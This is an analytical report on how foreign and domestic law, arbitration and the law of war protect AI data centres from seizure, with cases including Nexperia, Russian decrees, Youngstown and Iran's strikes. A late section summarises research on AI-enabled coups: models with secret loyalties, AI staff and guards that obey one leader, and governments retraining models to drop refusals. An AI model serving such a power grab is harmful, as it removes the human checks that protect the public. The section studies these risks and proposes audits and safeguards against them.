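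General regulation usually doesn't count as expropriation. Philip Morris, for example, lost its case against Uruguay's cigarette packaging laws in 2016. A host that rationed electricity for every heavy user would therefore be much safer from a claim than one that cut off only foreign clusters. A demand for half of a cluster's machine time is harder to classify, because the owner keeps the other half. The owner might do better to claim a breach of "fair and equitable treatment", a treaty standard that also covers arbitrary conduct that falls short of expropriation.

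Many treaties have an exception for essential security interests, but its scope is uncertain. In 2011 India cancelled a contract that let the company Devas use satellite spectrum, partly to reserve the spectrum for its armed forces. Devas's Mauritian investors and Deutsche Telekom brought claims under different treaties. The tribunal in the Mauritian case accepted the security defence for 60% of the spectrum, while the tribunal in the Deutsche Telekom case rejected it. A host state that moved military work onto a seized cluster could expect a similar dispute over how much of the cluster its military needed. Treaties based on the American model let the state judge for itself what its security requires, which leaves less room for such a dispute.

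### From a claim to a payment

The investor first needs a treaty that covers it. Quinn Emanuel cites a United Nations count of at least 2,608 investment agreements in force, but many pairs of countries have none. The investor then notifies the government and allows time for talks (six months under the treaty between China and the Netherlands). If the talks fail, a tribunal, usually of three arbitrators, decides whether it has jurisdiction, whether the state broke the treaty and how much the state owes.

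Arbitration takes years. An ExxonMobil subsidiary filed a claim against the Netherlands over gas production in September 2024, according to ICSID, the World Bank centre that administers many of these cases. Law360's *Tribunal Bifurcates Oil Investors' Claims Over Dutch Gas Tremor Levies* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the tribunal had agreed to decide on liability first and damages later. Tribunals can order interim measures, but do so cautiously. Mealey's *Tribunal Says Netherlands Should Suspend Litigation Opposing Oil Arbitration* (2025) reports that the tribunal in the same dispute told the Netherlands to halt domestic litigation but declined to forbid new levies on the company.

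Tribunals normally award money because they cannot make a government hand back a building. The ICSID Convention requires courts in other member states to enforce only an award's financial obligations. To collect, the investor has to find state property that immunity does not protect, usually commercial assets. Venezuela took over ConocoPhillips's oil projects in 2007. A tribunal awarded the company about $8.7 billion in 2019, and ConocoPhillips then had to pursue Venezuelan assets through foreign courts.

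The delay doesn't reduce the award, even if the cluster loses value quickly, because the tribunal values the cluster at the date of the taking and adds interest. But the money would arrive too late to save a developer that had lost its main training site, and the host state would already have used the machines for most of their useful life.

For example, a host might spend $1 billion to take over a site worth $30 billion, certain that it will gain control. If it expects to pay an award of $30 billion plus 5% annual interest after eight years, and discounts future costs by 10% a year, the award would cost it about $21 billion in today's terms. If the host thinks the investor has only an even chance of winning and collecting, the expected penalty is about $10 billion, far below the $29 billion needed to deter it.

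Suppose instead that the owner's engineers would leave, so the site would be worth only $10 billion to the host. The award would stay the same, because it reflects what the owner lost. The host would now gain $9 billion after its costs, so the same $10 billion penalty would deter it. Treaties therefore protect best against a host that would run the site badly.

### Why governments stopped expropriating

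Stephen Kobrin counted 511 acts of forced divestment by 76 developing countries between 1960 and 1976, affecting 1,535 foreign firms. The annual number peaked in the mid-1970s, then fell so far that Michael Minor titled his 1994 study *The Demise of Expropriation as an Instrument of LDC Policy*.

Investment treaties can't explain most of this fall. Most of today's bilateral investment treaties were signed after the 1980s. There were fewer than 400 at the end of that decade, when expropriation had already become rare. By then, governments had nationalised much of the foreign-owned oil industry, so there was less left to take. Kobrin also argued that governments had learned to tax and regulate foreign firms, which gave them much of the benefit without having to run them. The debt crisis of the 1980s then made governments compete for foreign capital. When oil and gas prices rose in the 2000s,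 Venezuela and Bolivia began nationalising again, although both had signed investment treaties.

Research on investment treaties mostly measures whether they attract investment, and the results are mixed. *What's the Risk?* (Kerner and Lawrence, 2014) found that American treaties were associated with more investment in fixed capital, such as plant and equipment, but not with other kinds of investment. This suggests that companies value the protection when they have assets they cannot move, such as a data centre's building and power supply. It is indirect evidence about whether treaties deter seizures, because investors may be wrong about how governments behave.

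Carolina Moehlecke's work on tobacco comes closer to testing whether legal claims restrain governments. She found that governments delayed new packaging rules while Philip Morris was challenging similar rules elsewhere. A pending claim can evidently make officials cautious about a regulation they can postpone, but it might not restrain a government that urgently wanted a cluster. Lauge Poulsen's research also shows that many developing countries didn't understand the risk in the treaties they signed until an investor sued them, so that risk couldn't have deterred them before then.

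### Who has the stronger hand after construction

Raymond Vernon's *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) gave the classic explanation of why governments turn on investors they once courted, which he called the "obsolescing bargain". A mining company can demand generous terms while it is still free to build elsewhere. Once it has spent its money on the mine and shown that the ore is profitable, it can't leave, and the government demands a larger share or takes over the mine.

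Data centres only partly fit this pattern. The building, substation and cooling plant are sunk costs, like a mineshaft, and Brookings warns that the expense of relocating could give host states leverage over American decisions during a diplomatic dispute. But the AI chips, the most valuable part of the site, need regular replacement. *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) puts their life at three to five years. Each time the chips are replaced, the host needs the company and its suppliers again, so the company regains some of the bargaining power that Vernon's mine owner lost permanently.

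Links with other businesses also protect a foreign investor. Leslie Johns and Rachel Wellhausen argue in *Under One Roof* (2016) that when a government breaks its promises to one firm, it also harms that firm's suppliers and customers in the country. Those firms have a reason to defend the investor, even if the courts are weak. Their case studies and statistical evidence support this argument, although firms may also build closer local ties where they already expect good treatment.

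A data centre that local banks and hospitals rely on would have many such defenders, while one that only trained models for a company in California would have few, since it would buy little locally except electricity. But heavy local use could also encourage a takeover, because a government may want control of a service that its hospitals can't do without.

### American chips in the Gulf

Analysts applied this reasoning to the Gulf in 2025, after President Trump announced large AI deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* describes a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies operating there. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* warns that if AI became important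 enough, the hosts might "even try to seize control of the chips".

Treaties would offer American companies little protection by default, because the United States has no bilateral investment treaty with either country. A company could own its site through a subsidiary in a country that has such a treaty, as Britain does with the Emirates, but it would have to do so before a dispute was foreseeable. In 2015 a tribunal dismissed Philip Morris's claim against Australia because the company had moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary after that point.

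Contracts could fill some of the gap by sending disputes to arbitration abroad and fixing the payment owed for early termination. How much they would help depends on terms that governments and companies had mostly not disclosed. Just Security notes that it was unclear who would own the chips and what penalties the United States could impose for violations. If G42 owned the whole cluster and American companies rented their share, the host could gain control by ending the leases. The tenants would then have a claim for breach of contract but would never have owned the chips.

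Dependence on American supply is a more serious deterrent. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy call the threat to stop future export licences the US government's strongest tool. In 2025, China could not offer a substitute on this scale. According to Just Security, the first planned deployment of Huawei's AI chips outside China, in Malaysia, involved 3,000 of them.

However, the reported division of the chips weakens this threat. Suppose deliveries run at 500,000 a year and each chip lasts four years. The host would eventually hold two million chips, of which American companies would own 1.6 million, with an average of two years of life left. Seizing them would give the host 3.2 million chip-years. A cut-off would deprive G42 of 100,000 new chips a year, or 400,000 chip-years annually, so it would have to last eight years to cancel the gain. If the chips G42 missed were twice as powerful as the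 seized ones, it would have to last four.

This arithmetic leaves out much that would discourage a seizure. The host would lose the tenants' payments and the foreign engineers, and would risk its military relationship with the United States. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also doubt that a state could easily nationalise separate data centres and combine them. A host with a larger share of the chips would have more to lose from a cut-off, but it would also control more computing capacity from the start.

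### Nexperia: fifty days of Dutch control

The Chinese company Wingtech owns Nexperia, a Dutch manufacturer of simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. Nexperia's case shows what can happen when a government overrides a foreign owner in a strategic industry, though the company has no AI clusters to seize.

On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economics minister invoked an emergency law, the Goods Availability Act, for the first time since 1952. He accused Zhang Xuezheng, chief executive of the chipmaker Nexperia and founder of its Chinese owner, Wingtech, of improperly transferring technology and funds to a foreign entity. The order left the shares with Wingtech. According to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), the order let the minister block or reverse company decisions while normal production continued. Jacobs reports in *Dutch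 government hands chipmaker Nexperia back to Chinese owner after political standoff* that the United States had also pressed for Zhang's removal.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal intervened separately in October at the request of Nexperia executives. It suspended Zhang and put all but one of the shares under an administrator. The court explains in *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* that this was not an expropriation, because the Wingtech subsidiary that held the shares still owns them and has only temporarily lost its voting majority.

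China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. One of them, in Dongguan, had handled about 70% of the company's shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Honda had to halt production of some cars. After Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in late October, China agreed to allow the exports to resume. On 19 November, the Dutch minister suspended his order, which had been in force for 50 days.

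The investment treaty can't have forced him to do so. Wingtech had reportedly filed only a notice of arbitration, which started the six-month waiting period, and no tribunal had heard the case. Retaliation fits the timing much better. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) presents the suspension as a response to the measures China had taken to restore supply after its export ban. Orrick's *China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026) notes that the United States also suspended its "50% Rule" for a year. That rule extends export restrictions to companies that a restricted firm owns, so suspending it removed some of the American pressure behind the Dutch intervention.

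Retaliation did not restore Wingtech's control of Nexperia. The court's measures stayed in place, and in February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into Nexperia's management, adding that the minister's order had played no role in its decision. The minister could negotiate with Beijing over his own order, but he could not set aside a court ruling as part of a deal.

Wingtech said in May 2026 that it would seek more than $8 billion under the treaty, according to NL Times' *Chinese owner of Nexperia demands $8 billion from Netherlands over government takeover* (2026). Wolters Kluwer's analysis, written soon after the suspension, describes an expropriation claim as doubtful because the minister had not yet used his powers to block a major decision. It says the order may have breached the fair-treatment standard, because the Dutch government appears to have stretched a law meant for war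 or similar emergencies. But misusing domestic law breaches that standard only if the misuse is blatant or in bad faith, which the analysis describes as doubtful here. The treaty has no security exception, so the Netherlands would have to plead necessity under customary law, which requires a grave and imminent peril and no other way of averting it.

Wingtech has meanwhile had some success in Chinese courts. It sued Nexperia in Dongguan, where the court froze 2.1 billion yuan (about $315 million) in assets, along with Nexperia's stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. In November 2026, the Dutch court ordered Wingtech to withdraw claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech responded that the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's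 provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

Both companies have lost heavily. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports that Nexperia lost control of the five subsidiaries in late 2025. Wingtech's revenue fell by 93% in the first nine months of 2026. In effect, the business split along the border, and each country's courts decide who controls the part on their own territory.

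A data centre on one site can't split like this, so the owner's home state would need leverage elsewhere. A chip embargo would take much longer to hurt than China's export ban, which left carmakers short of parts within weeks. Stopping software support and withdrawing engineers would put the host state under pressure closer to what the Dutch government faced.

### Russian takeovers since 2023

Retaliation helped to end the Dutch order, but Russia gave retaliation as its reason for taking over foreign companies. In April 2023, President Putin signed a decree that let the state put assets from "unfriendly" countries under temporary management, which he presented as a response to foreign measures against Russian property. Germany had taken control of Gazprom's German subsidiary a year earlier. Russia first applied the decree to the Russian power businesses of Finland's Fortum and Germany's Uniper.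 In July, it took over the local operations of the food company Danone and the brewer Carlsberg.

As with Nexperia, the foreign owners kept legal title but lost control. Danone and Carlsberg later sold their businesses to Russian buyers. By late 2024, Russia required companies leaving voluntarily to sell at a discount of at least 60% to market value and to pay 35% of market value to the state budget. A tribunal could treat such rules as an indirect expropriation, although a seller that signed a settlement may have given up its claim.

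Most of the usual penalties could do little more to deter Russia. Western governments had already frozen its reserves and restricted its trade, and many foreign investors were leaving anyway. An unfavourable arbitration award would also be one of many that Russia had not paid. Former shareholders of the oil company Yukos won $50 billion from Russia in 2014, and Russia was still fighting the award in the Dutch Supreme Court in 2025.

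Yet Russia took over only some of the foreign companies it could have. In March 2025 it also returned the local business of Ariston, an Italian maker of water heaters, after holding it for 11 months. A government may hold back because it can use the threat of seizing the remaining companies as leverage, or because it wants some foreign investors to stay. The return was worth a good deal to Ariston because a heater factory can make much the same products a year later. But at the 40% annual decline in the earlier invented example, a state that held a computing cluster for 11 months would already have received more than a third of the cluster's total yield.

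## When a government takes control of computing capacity at home

Investment treaties and the customary law on expropriation protect only foreign owners, so a company cannot rely on them when its own government takes over its data centre. Human rights law offers a little protection. A protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the possessions of nationals as well as foreigners, but Russia left the Convention in September 2022 and the United States was never a party. The main UN treaty on civil and political rights contains no right to property. A company in this position therefore depends almost entirely on domestic law.

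### Russia's two decrees

Vladimir Putin signed Decree 604 on 24 August 2026. It lets the government put critical infrastructure under "temporary administration" if the owner fails to protect it or is slow to repair it. The federal property agency normally becomes the administrator and gains all the owner's powers except the power to sell, according to a summary by the law firm Lidings, *Critical Infrastructure Facilities Face the Risk of Temporary Administration* (2026). The government acts on the president's instruction, and according to Klerk.ru's *Склад, терминал, котельная* (2026), neither a court nor a prosecutor has to approve.

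The decree covers communications facilities without naming data centres, but RTK-TsOD, a large Russian operator, told Kommersant (*Стойки за ценой не постоят*, 2026) that data centres definitely fall under it. According to Meduza's *Here's what we know about Putin's decree empowering the Russian state* (2026), before the decree the state had used temporary administration only against foreign-owned companies, and had taken businesses from Russian owners through prosecutors' lawsuits. The new procedure lets the state take control of Russian-owned businesses without a lawsuit.

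Owners can hardly be sure that they are complying. Ineffective defence against drones is one of the grounds for a takeover, yet a company needs clearance from several agencies to switch on a jammer. Experts cited by Meduza also found no specific standards or repair deadlines in the decree. First Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov promised that the government would use the decree selectively, and said in early September that it had not yet taken over any company this way, according to Infox.ru's *Мантуров* (2026).

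After Ukrainian drones hit several Russian data centres in October, Putin signed Decree 802 on 2 November. The decree gave owners of non-state data centres ten days to reserve 10% of their space and capacity for online services that the state wants to keep running.

| | Decree 604 | Decree 802 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Owner fails to protect or repair a facility | Selected online services need capacity |
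| What the owner loses | Control of some or all of its property in Russia | Use of the reserved 10% |
| Who decides | The government, on the president's instruction | A government subcommission |
| Money | Income from the property pays for its administration | A fee, which the subcommission caps |
| Timing | No limit on duration | Handover within 24 hours |

Operators may keep using the reserve until the subcommission asks for it. Vedomosti's *Владельцев ЦОДов обязали за 10 дней зарезервировать 10% мощностей* (2026) gives two estimates of its size. One is 8,600 racks with 90 to 100 megawatts of electrical supply. The other, by Timofey Voronin, a researcher at Moscow State University, is 7,000 to 8,000 racks with up to 50 megawatts for the servers themselves. He estimates that these racks earn their owners 10 to 15 billion roubles a year, and he doubts that the capped fee will cover the cost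 of keeping capacity ready. Inc. Russia reports that the state will pay only for capacity it uses, not for racks kept empty for it.

CNews' *Дата-центры могут передать под временное управление за отказ резервировать мощности* (2026), citing three unnamed sources, reports that the digital ministry warned operators that missing the 12 November deadline could lead to temporary administration under Decree 604. A company that refused to reserve a tenth of its capacity would then risk losing control of all of it. That gives the owner a strong reason to comply, which makes it easier for the state to take the capacity.

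Operators began to prepare within weeks. Datahouse and Key Point wrote to customers asking which racks they could give up, and said the operators would choose for anyone who did not answer. Selectel changed its contracts so that it can cut off service immediately if a state body requires it. The ministry was preparing guidance that would treat such disconnections as force majeure, an event that excuses a company from its contract. But a lawyer quoted by Inc. Russia says the decree itself gives operators no automatic right to disconnect customers and does not free them from liability for the downtime.

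The state had not yet set up a process for calling on the reserve. In late November, the subcommission's rules were still awaiting final approval, according to ServerNews' *Российские ЦОД просят клиентов самим определить, какие ресурсы они отдадут*. Reports conflict on whether the rule covers companies' private data centres. CNews says it applies only to operators that rent out capacity, while an industry representative told reporters that the ministry had included corporate sites.

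The decree is meant to keep public services online, and most of the racks probably hold ordinary servers. But CNews reports that the calculation includes equipment that operators own and rent out as cloud services, which could bring GPUs into the reserve. At least three of the ten largest operators were also negotiating with Central Asian providers for backup storage and GPU rental, according to *Российские компании попросили разрешить им использовать зарубежные дата-центры* (2026). They need approval from the subcommission and the security service to use foreign capacity under the decree.

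### How the Supreme Court stopped the steel seizure

The leading American case arose during the Korean War. On 8 April 1952, hours before steelworkers were due to strike over pay, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman feared that a stoppage would leave the army short of weapons. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills on the government's behalf. Truman reported the seizure to Congress, which neither approved nor overruled it.

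The companies sued. A government lawyer told the trial judge, David Pine, that only elections and impeachment limited the president's power in an emergency. Pine disagreed and barred the seizure on 30 April, but an appeals court suspended his order the same day. The Supreme Court took the case within days and ruled against Truman, six to three, on 2 June in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

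Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Two statutes allowed the government to take property, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected seizure as a way to settle labour disputes.

Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which ranks a president's power by what Congress has done:

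- With authorisation from Congress, the president's power is at its greatest.
- If Congress has been silent, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the answer is likely to depend on circumstances.
- Against the will of Congress, the president's power is at its lowest, and he can rely only on powers that the Constitution gives him and that Congress cannot control.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group. Truman thought the Court was wrong, but he ordered Sawyer to return the mills the day it ruled. The workers then went on strike for 53 days.

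The government had held the mills for 55 days. In the earlier hypothetical of a cluster whose annual yield falls by 40% each year, whoever seized it would collect about 6% of its total yield in 55 days. A court that works this quickly protects computing capacity far better than an arbitration that takes eight years, although 55 days might be long enough to train a useful model and copy it.

Truman's compliance is good evidence that a court can reverse a seizure in wartime, because he gave up something he believed the army needed. But it is only one case, and Truman was unpopular and lacked support from Congress. Other seizures lasted longer. In 1944, after Franklin Roosevelt ordered a takeover of the retailer Montgomery Ward, soldiers carried its chairman out of his office. The government returned the business in 1945, before the Supreme Court could decide the case. Abraham Lincoln did not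 comply in 1861 when Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled that the president had no power to suspend prisoners' right to challenge their detention.

### What American law allows for data centres

One statute Black mentioned, the Defense Production Act of 1950, originally let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to lapse in 1953. As the act stood in early 2026, the president could still require a company to accept a government order and fill it before its other orders, if he considered this necessary for national defence. He could also "allocate materials, services, and facilities".

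A priority order would suit a government that wanted computing time. The Pentagon could order capacity from a cloud company, which would have to put that order ahead of its other customers. The government would pay, and the company would keep its building and chips. The regulations let a supplier refuse an order for something it does not supply, but a company that rents out GPUs could hardly claim that it doesn't supply computing capacity.

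The power to allocate facilities is harder to interpret. A broad reading might let a president assign a whole cluster to a government project for months. But the law once had a separate section on requisition, which Congress let expire, and this suggests that allocation means something less than taking possession. A lapse is weaker evidence of what Congress wants than a ban, so judges could reasonably place such an order in any of Jackson's groups.

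Some older statutes allow the government to take possession of private facilities. Under a 1948 conscription law, the president can take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces, but the law refers to "articles or materials", and computation may be neither. The Communications Act allows the president to take control of wire communication facilities, with compensation, after proclaiming a war or threat of war. Congress wrote that provision with telephones and telegraphs in mind, and a government would have to persuade a court that it covers an AI data center.

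President Biden had already applied the Defense Production Act to AI in an October 2023 executive order, which used the act's provisions on gathering information from industry to make companies report large computing clusters. Critics objected that he was stretching an emergency law into general regulation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, even temporarily. The rule protects owners better than their customers. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steel company's entire output of plate for a year, and a customer that had contracted to buy some of it at a low price sought compensation. The Supreme Court refused because the government had taken the steel, not the contract. An AI developer that rents a requisitioned cluster could lose for the same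 reason. It might not be able to sue the cloud company either, since the Defense Production Act protects companies from damages claims when they break contracts to comply with the act.

### The threat against Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree, and threatened otherwise to compel it under the Defense Production Act or to label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. Anthropic replied that the threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was indispensable and the second that it was dangerous.

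About an hour before the deadline, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation after the deadline had passed. Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation under a different statute while it considered the case.

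Neither ruling concerned the Defense Production Act, because the government had not invoked it. If it had, much would have depended on whether Claude without those restrictions was a service Anthropic already supplied or a new product it could refuse to make. The dispute was about the terms for using a model, not possession of machines, so it is only indirect evidence about requisition. It shows that an AI company can quickly get a judge to examine a government's reasons, and that a favourable ruling may cover only some of the measures against the company.

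### What makes a court's order effective

The steel companies won because the judges were willing to rule against a wartime president, the president obeyed the ruling, and the owners could afford to sue. Domestic law restrains a government only where all three conditions hold. Russian operators can also sue, but Decree 604 lets the government act before a court rules, and its grounds are so vague that a judge would have little basis for finding a takeover unlawful. Putin also cited Russia's laws on martial law, defence and security as authority for the decree, so even a strict court might find a takeover lawful.

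An owner may also decide not to sue. A cloud company that earns billions from government contracts has a lot to lose by challenging a requisition order, and it may welcome an order that pays well. Its customers would then have the most reason to object, but *Omnia* shows that their claims are weaker. If the order is classified, they may not know about it and so can't contest it.

Governments can also obey a ruling and pursue the same goal by other legal means. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that an emergency-powers statute did not authorise many of Trump's tariffs. His administration stopped collecting them and imposed new ones under another law. A government that lost a case over a data centre might similarly turn to permits, power supply or contracts. The change would still delay it, and the new means would have their own limits.

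### Whether AI could remove the need for cooperation

When Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, needed the companies' presidents to run them. If Truman had defied the Supreme Court's ruling against the seizure, the presidents could have stopped. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this kind of check. Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems could do these jobs, a leader who controlled the systems would no longer need those people's cooperation.

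The report describes several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its models that would remain after the government adopted them. A small group could keep sole access to models far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Computing capacity matters in all of these cases because AI workers run on it. A leader who requisitioned a cluster could use it to replace some of the people who might have refused the next order, and AI systems could then help operate and guard the cluster. Judges could still declare the requisition unlawful, but the marshals and officials who have to carry out the judgment might face AI staff and guards that would never change sides.

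This argument is a deduction about future systems, and there is no case to test it against. A government today also needs many people to take control of computing capacity. Voronin told Vedomosti that installing, connecting and testing servers takes several days to several weeks, so he doubts that Russian operators can meet the 24-hour deadline.

Human cooperation is also a less reliable safeguard than the argument may suggest. Within weeks, Russian operators started asking customers to give up racks, before the body entitled to demand them was working. Where people comply so readily, replacing them with machines would remove little restraint. Replacing them would matter more in the United States, where companies and officials have sometimes refused, though even there Roosevelt found soldiers willing to remove a company chairman from his office.

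AI systems might obey the law more strictly than frightened officials. Davidson and his co-authors propose that developers train models to refuse to help anyone seize power, and that outsiders audit them for secret loyalties. They also want armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers, so that no single person can command enough of it to stage a coup. These measures could preserve some of the check that human staff now provide.

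A government can also try to remove the safeguards. If it had a model's weights and the machines to retrain it, it could train the model to stop refusing. The Anthropic dispute began with a demand to drop restrictions. If the Defense Production Act allows the government to compel a developer to do that, a model would keep refusing to help only as long as courts protected the developer. Having several suppliers would help only if the government could not make the same demand of them all.

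## What the law of war allows: striking, capturing and using data centres

Domestic courts may restrain a government that takes over a data centre at home, but they have little power over an enemy army. The law of war limits what that army may do, and its rules are the same for invaders and defenders. A state that broke the UN Charter by invading may therefore still capture some property lawfully.

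### When a data centre becomes a target

Armies may attack only military objectives. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets two tests. An object must contribute effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage at the time. Everything else is a civilian object. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the "War-Sustaining" Debate* notes that Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. Iran, Israel and the United States are not, but customary law binds them to the same definition.

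Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt apply these tests to computing in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. They consider the first fairly easy to meet. A data centre that stores military intelligence or runs an army's AI tools passes it, while one that only holds personnel files on park rangers does not. A contract between the owner and an army isn't enough, because the army's work has to run in that particular building. The second test is harder to meet, since the attacker must expect a concrete gain, not a speculative one. Backups elsewhere make the gain smaller, but it can still be definite.

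A data centre's past use does not make it a lawful target. The Intercept discusses an $11 billion Amazon site in Indiana with 500,000 chips that were used to help build Claude, the Anthropic model that American forces reportedly used in planning strikes on Iran. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a legal scholar, told the publication that the site might be targetable if it were currently training a model in military use, but not because of earlier training. A training cluster could therefore gain or lose its protection from attack within weeks.

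The United States also counts objects that sustain an enemy's war effort economically, such as oil exports, as military objectives, but many other states and lawyers reject this. On the American view, an attacker might try to justify hitting a data centre because its profits help fund a war. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* examines 21 Ukrainian strikes on the Russian online retailer Wildberries and objects to similar reasoning. It argues that justifying the strikes by the company's fiscal importance treats the whole business as the target, when the law requires a decision about each building.

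### Shared servers and proportionality

Commercial clouds move work between sites according to demand, and operators hide the details for security. Buzatu (2026) argues in *Bombing Clouds* that this makes the legal tests very hard to apply, because an outsider can't see whose data a building is processing. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military and must treat it as civilian if doubt remains, so an army that followed these rules would seldom strike a commercial cloud site.

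Suppose an army knows that a tenth of a site's servers process its enemy's intelligence, while the rest serve banks and hospitals. On the dominant view, the whole building is a military objective. The attack must still be proportionate, meaning that the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects must not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Klonowska and Schmitt describe two ways of counting that harm. The United States and Israel would leave out the destroyed civilian servers because they are part of the target. The International Committee of the Red Cross would include them, and would expect the attacker to consider a narrower method, such as disabling the military servers with a cyber operation.

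On either view, the attacker must count foreseeable deaths and injuries, such as those caused when a hospital loses systems its patients depend on. Losing access to a banking app doesn't count unless it leads to physical harm. Lawyers disagree about whether erased data counts as damage. There is also no numerical threshold for "excessive" harm, so a government with a plausible claim of military use has a lot of room to justify a strike.

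States can reduce the danger to civilians by keeping military computing in separate data centres, although this makes attacks on those centres easier to justify. South Korea runs a dedicated defence data centre, and Microsoft reserves cloud regions in Iowa and Virginia for the Pentagon. Russia's order that commercial operators reserve capacity for state services could increase the danger to civilians if any of those services were military.

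### What an army may do with a captured site

Because Article 52(2) mentions capture, an army may storm a data centre that it could lawfully bomb. If anything, the law favours capture, because attackers must choose methods that limit civilian harm where feasible, and troops who took a site shared with a hospital intact could leave the hospital's servers running. However, commanders may take the risk to their own soldiers into account, so the law rarely obliges them to attempt capture. Soldiers who walk into an undefended civilian data centre without using violence have not attacked it, and the legal questions are about what they do with the property.

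The main rules, in the Hague Regulations of 1907, forbid pillage, which includes soldiers looting for themselves, and forbid an occupier from confiscating private property. But an occupier may requisition goods and services for the needs of the occupying army, in proportion to local resources, and should pay in cash, or give a receipt and pay as soon as possible. It may also seize privately owned munitions of war and equipment "adapted for the transmission of news", but must return them and settle compensation when peace is made.

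The rules for state property are looser. An occupier may take movable state property that is useful for military operations, and it doesn't have to pay. It may use public buildings but must preserve them and does not become their owner.

| | Commercial cloud site | Government data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Use for the occupying army's needs, with payment | Use without ownership, preserving its value |
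| Network equipment | Seize, then return and compensate at peace | Seize |
| AI servers | Requisition for the occupying army's needs, with payment; seizure disputed | Take if movable and useful for military operations |
| Training a model for use at home | Generally forbidden | Probably allowed on servers it may take |

A university's or city's cluster would belong in the first column, because the regulations treat educational and municipal property as private even if the state owns it.

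The table involves some guesswork, since the drafters had telegraphs in mind. Their wording fits routers and fibre links well, but it fits GPUs less well because they mostly calculate. An occupier might call the GPUs munitions of war instead. In 1956, a Singapore court rejected a similar argument about oil that Japan took from Dutch-owned fields in Sumatra during the Second World War. The court held that crude oil in the ground was not a munition of war, and that Japan had plundered it to supply its war effort at home and abroad, so the Dutch companies had kept their title. By analogy, an occupier could requisition a commercial cluster to run its local garrison's communications, but not to train a model for its whole economy.

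Paying the owner does not make a forced sale lawful. In 1948, an American tribunal trying managers of the German chemical company IG Farben held that using the pressure of occupation to acquire factories broke the Hague Regulations even if the buyer paid. Staff also have some protection. An occupier may require local civilians to do some kinds of work, but the Fourth Geneva Convention forbids it to force them to take part in military operations. Engineers at a captured cluster could therefore lawfully refuse to run an enemy's targeting software, although refusing armed soldiers would be dangerous.

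With the 40% annual decline assumed earlier, a cluster that an occupier returned after a five-year war would have only about 8% of its total yield left. Penalties for breaking the rules are also slow. Uganda occupied part of the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 1998 to 2003, and in 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered it to pay $325 million in reparations, including $60 million for natural resources. Individuals can go to prison, as the industrialist Alfried Krupp did in 1948, partly for plundering machinery from occupied factories. But the American authorities released him in 1951 and returned his confiscated fortune.

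The targeting rules are a faster deterrent than the courts. If the captor runs military work on the machines, the site becomes a military objective that the other side may lawfully bomb, which makes it less valuable to capture.

### Iran's strikes in the Gulf

Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain on 1 March 2026. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati cloud region failed together, so the usual protection of running a service in more than one zone failed too. The taxi and delivery company Careem was back within 48 hours, according to *The world's internet infrastructure is under threat* (Inverarity, 2026). But in September Amazon said it could not restore data held only at two of the sites, according to Mint's *Decoded*.

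Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility for the strikes and said they attacked the sites because they supported enemy military and intelligence activities. Sources quote the statement differently, and the difference matters legally. In the version that Klonowska and Schmitt quote, the purpose was "to identify" this role, which would mean attacking first and finding out afterwards, as the law forbids. In The Intercept's version, Iran wanted to highlight a role it already believed the sites had, which would at least be a claim about a military objective.

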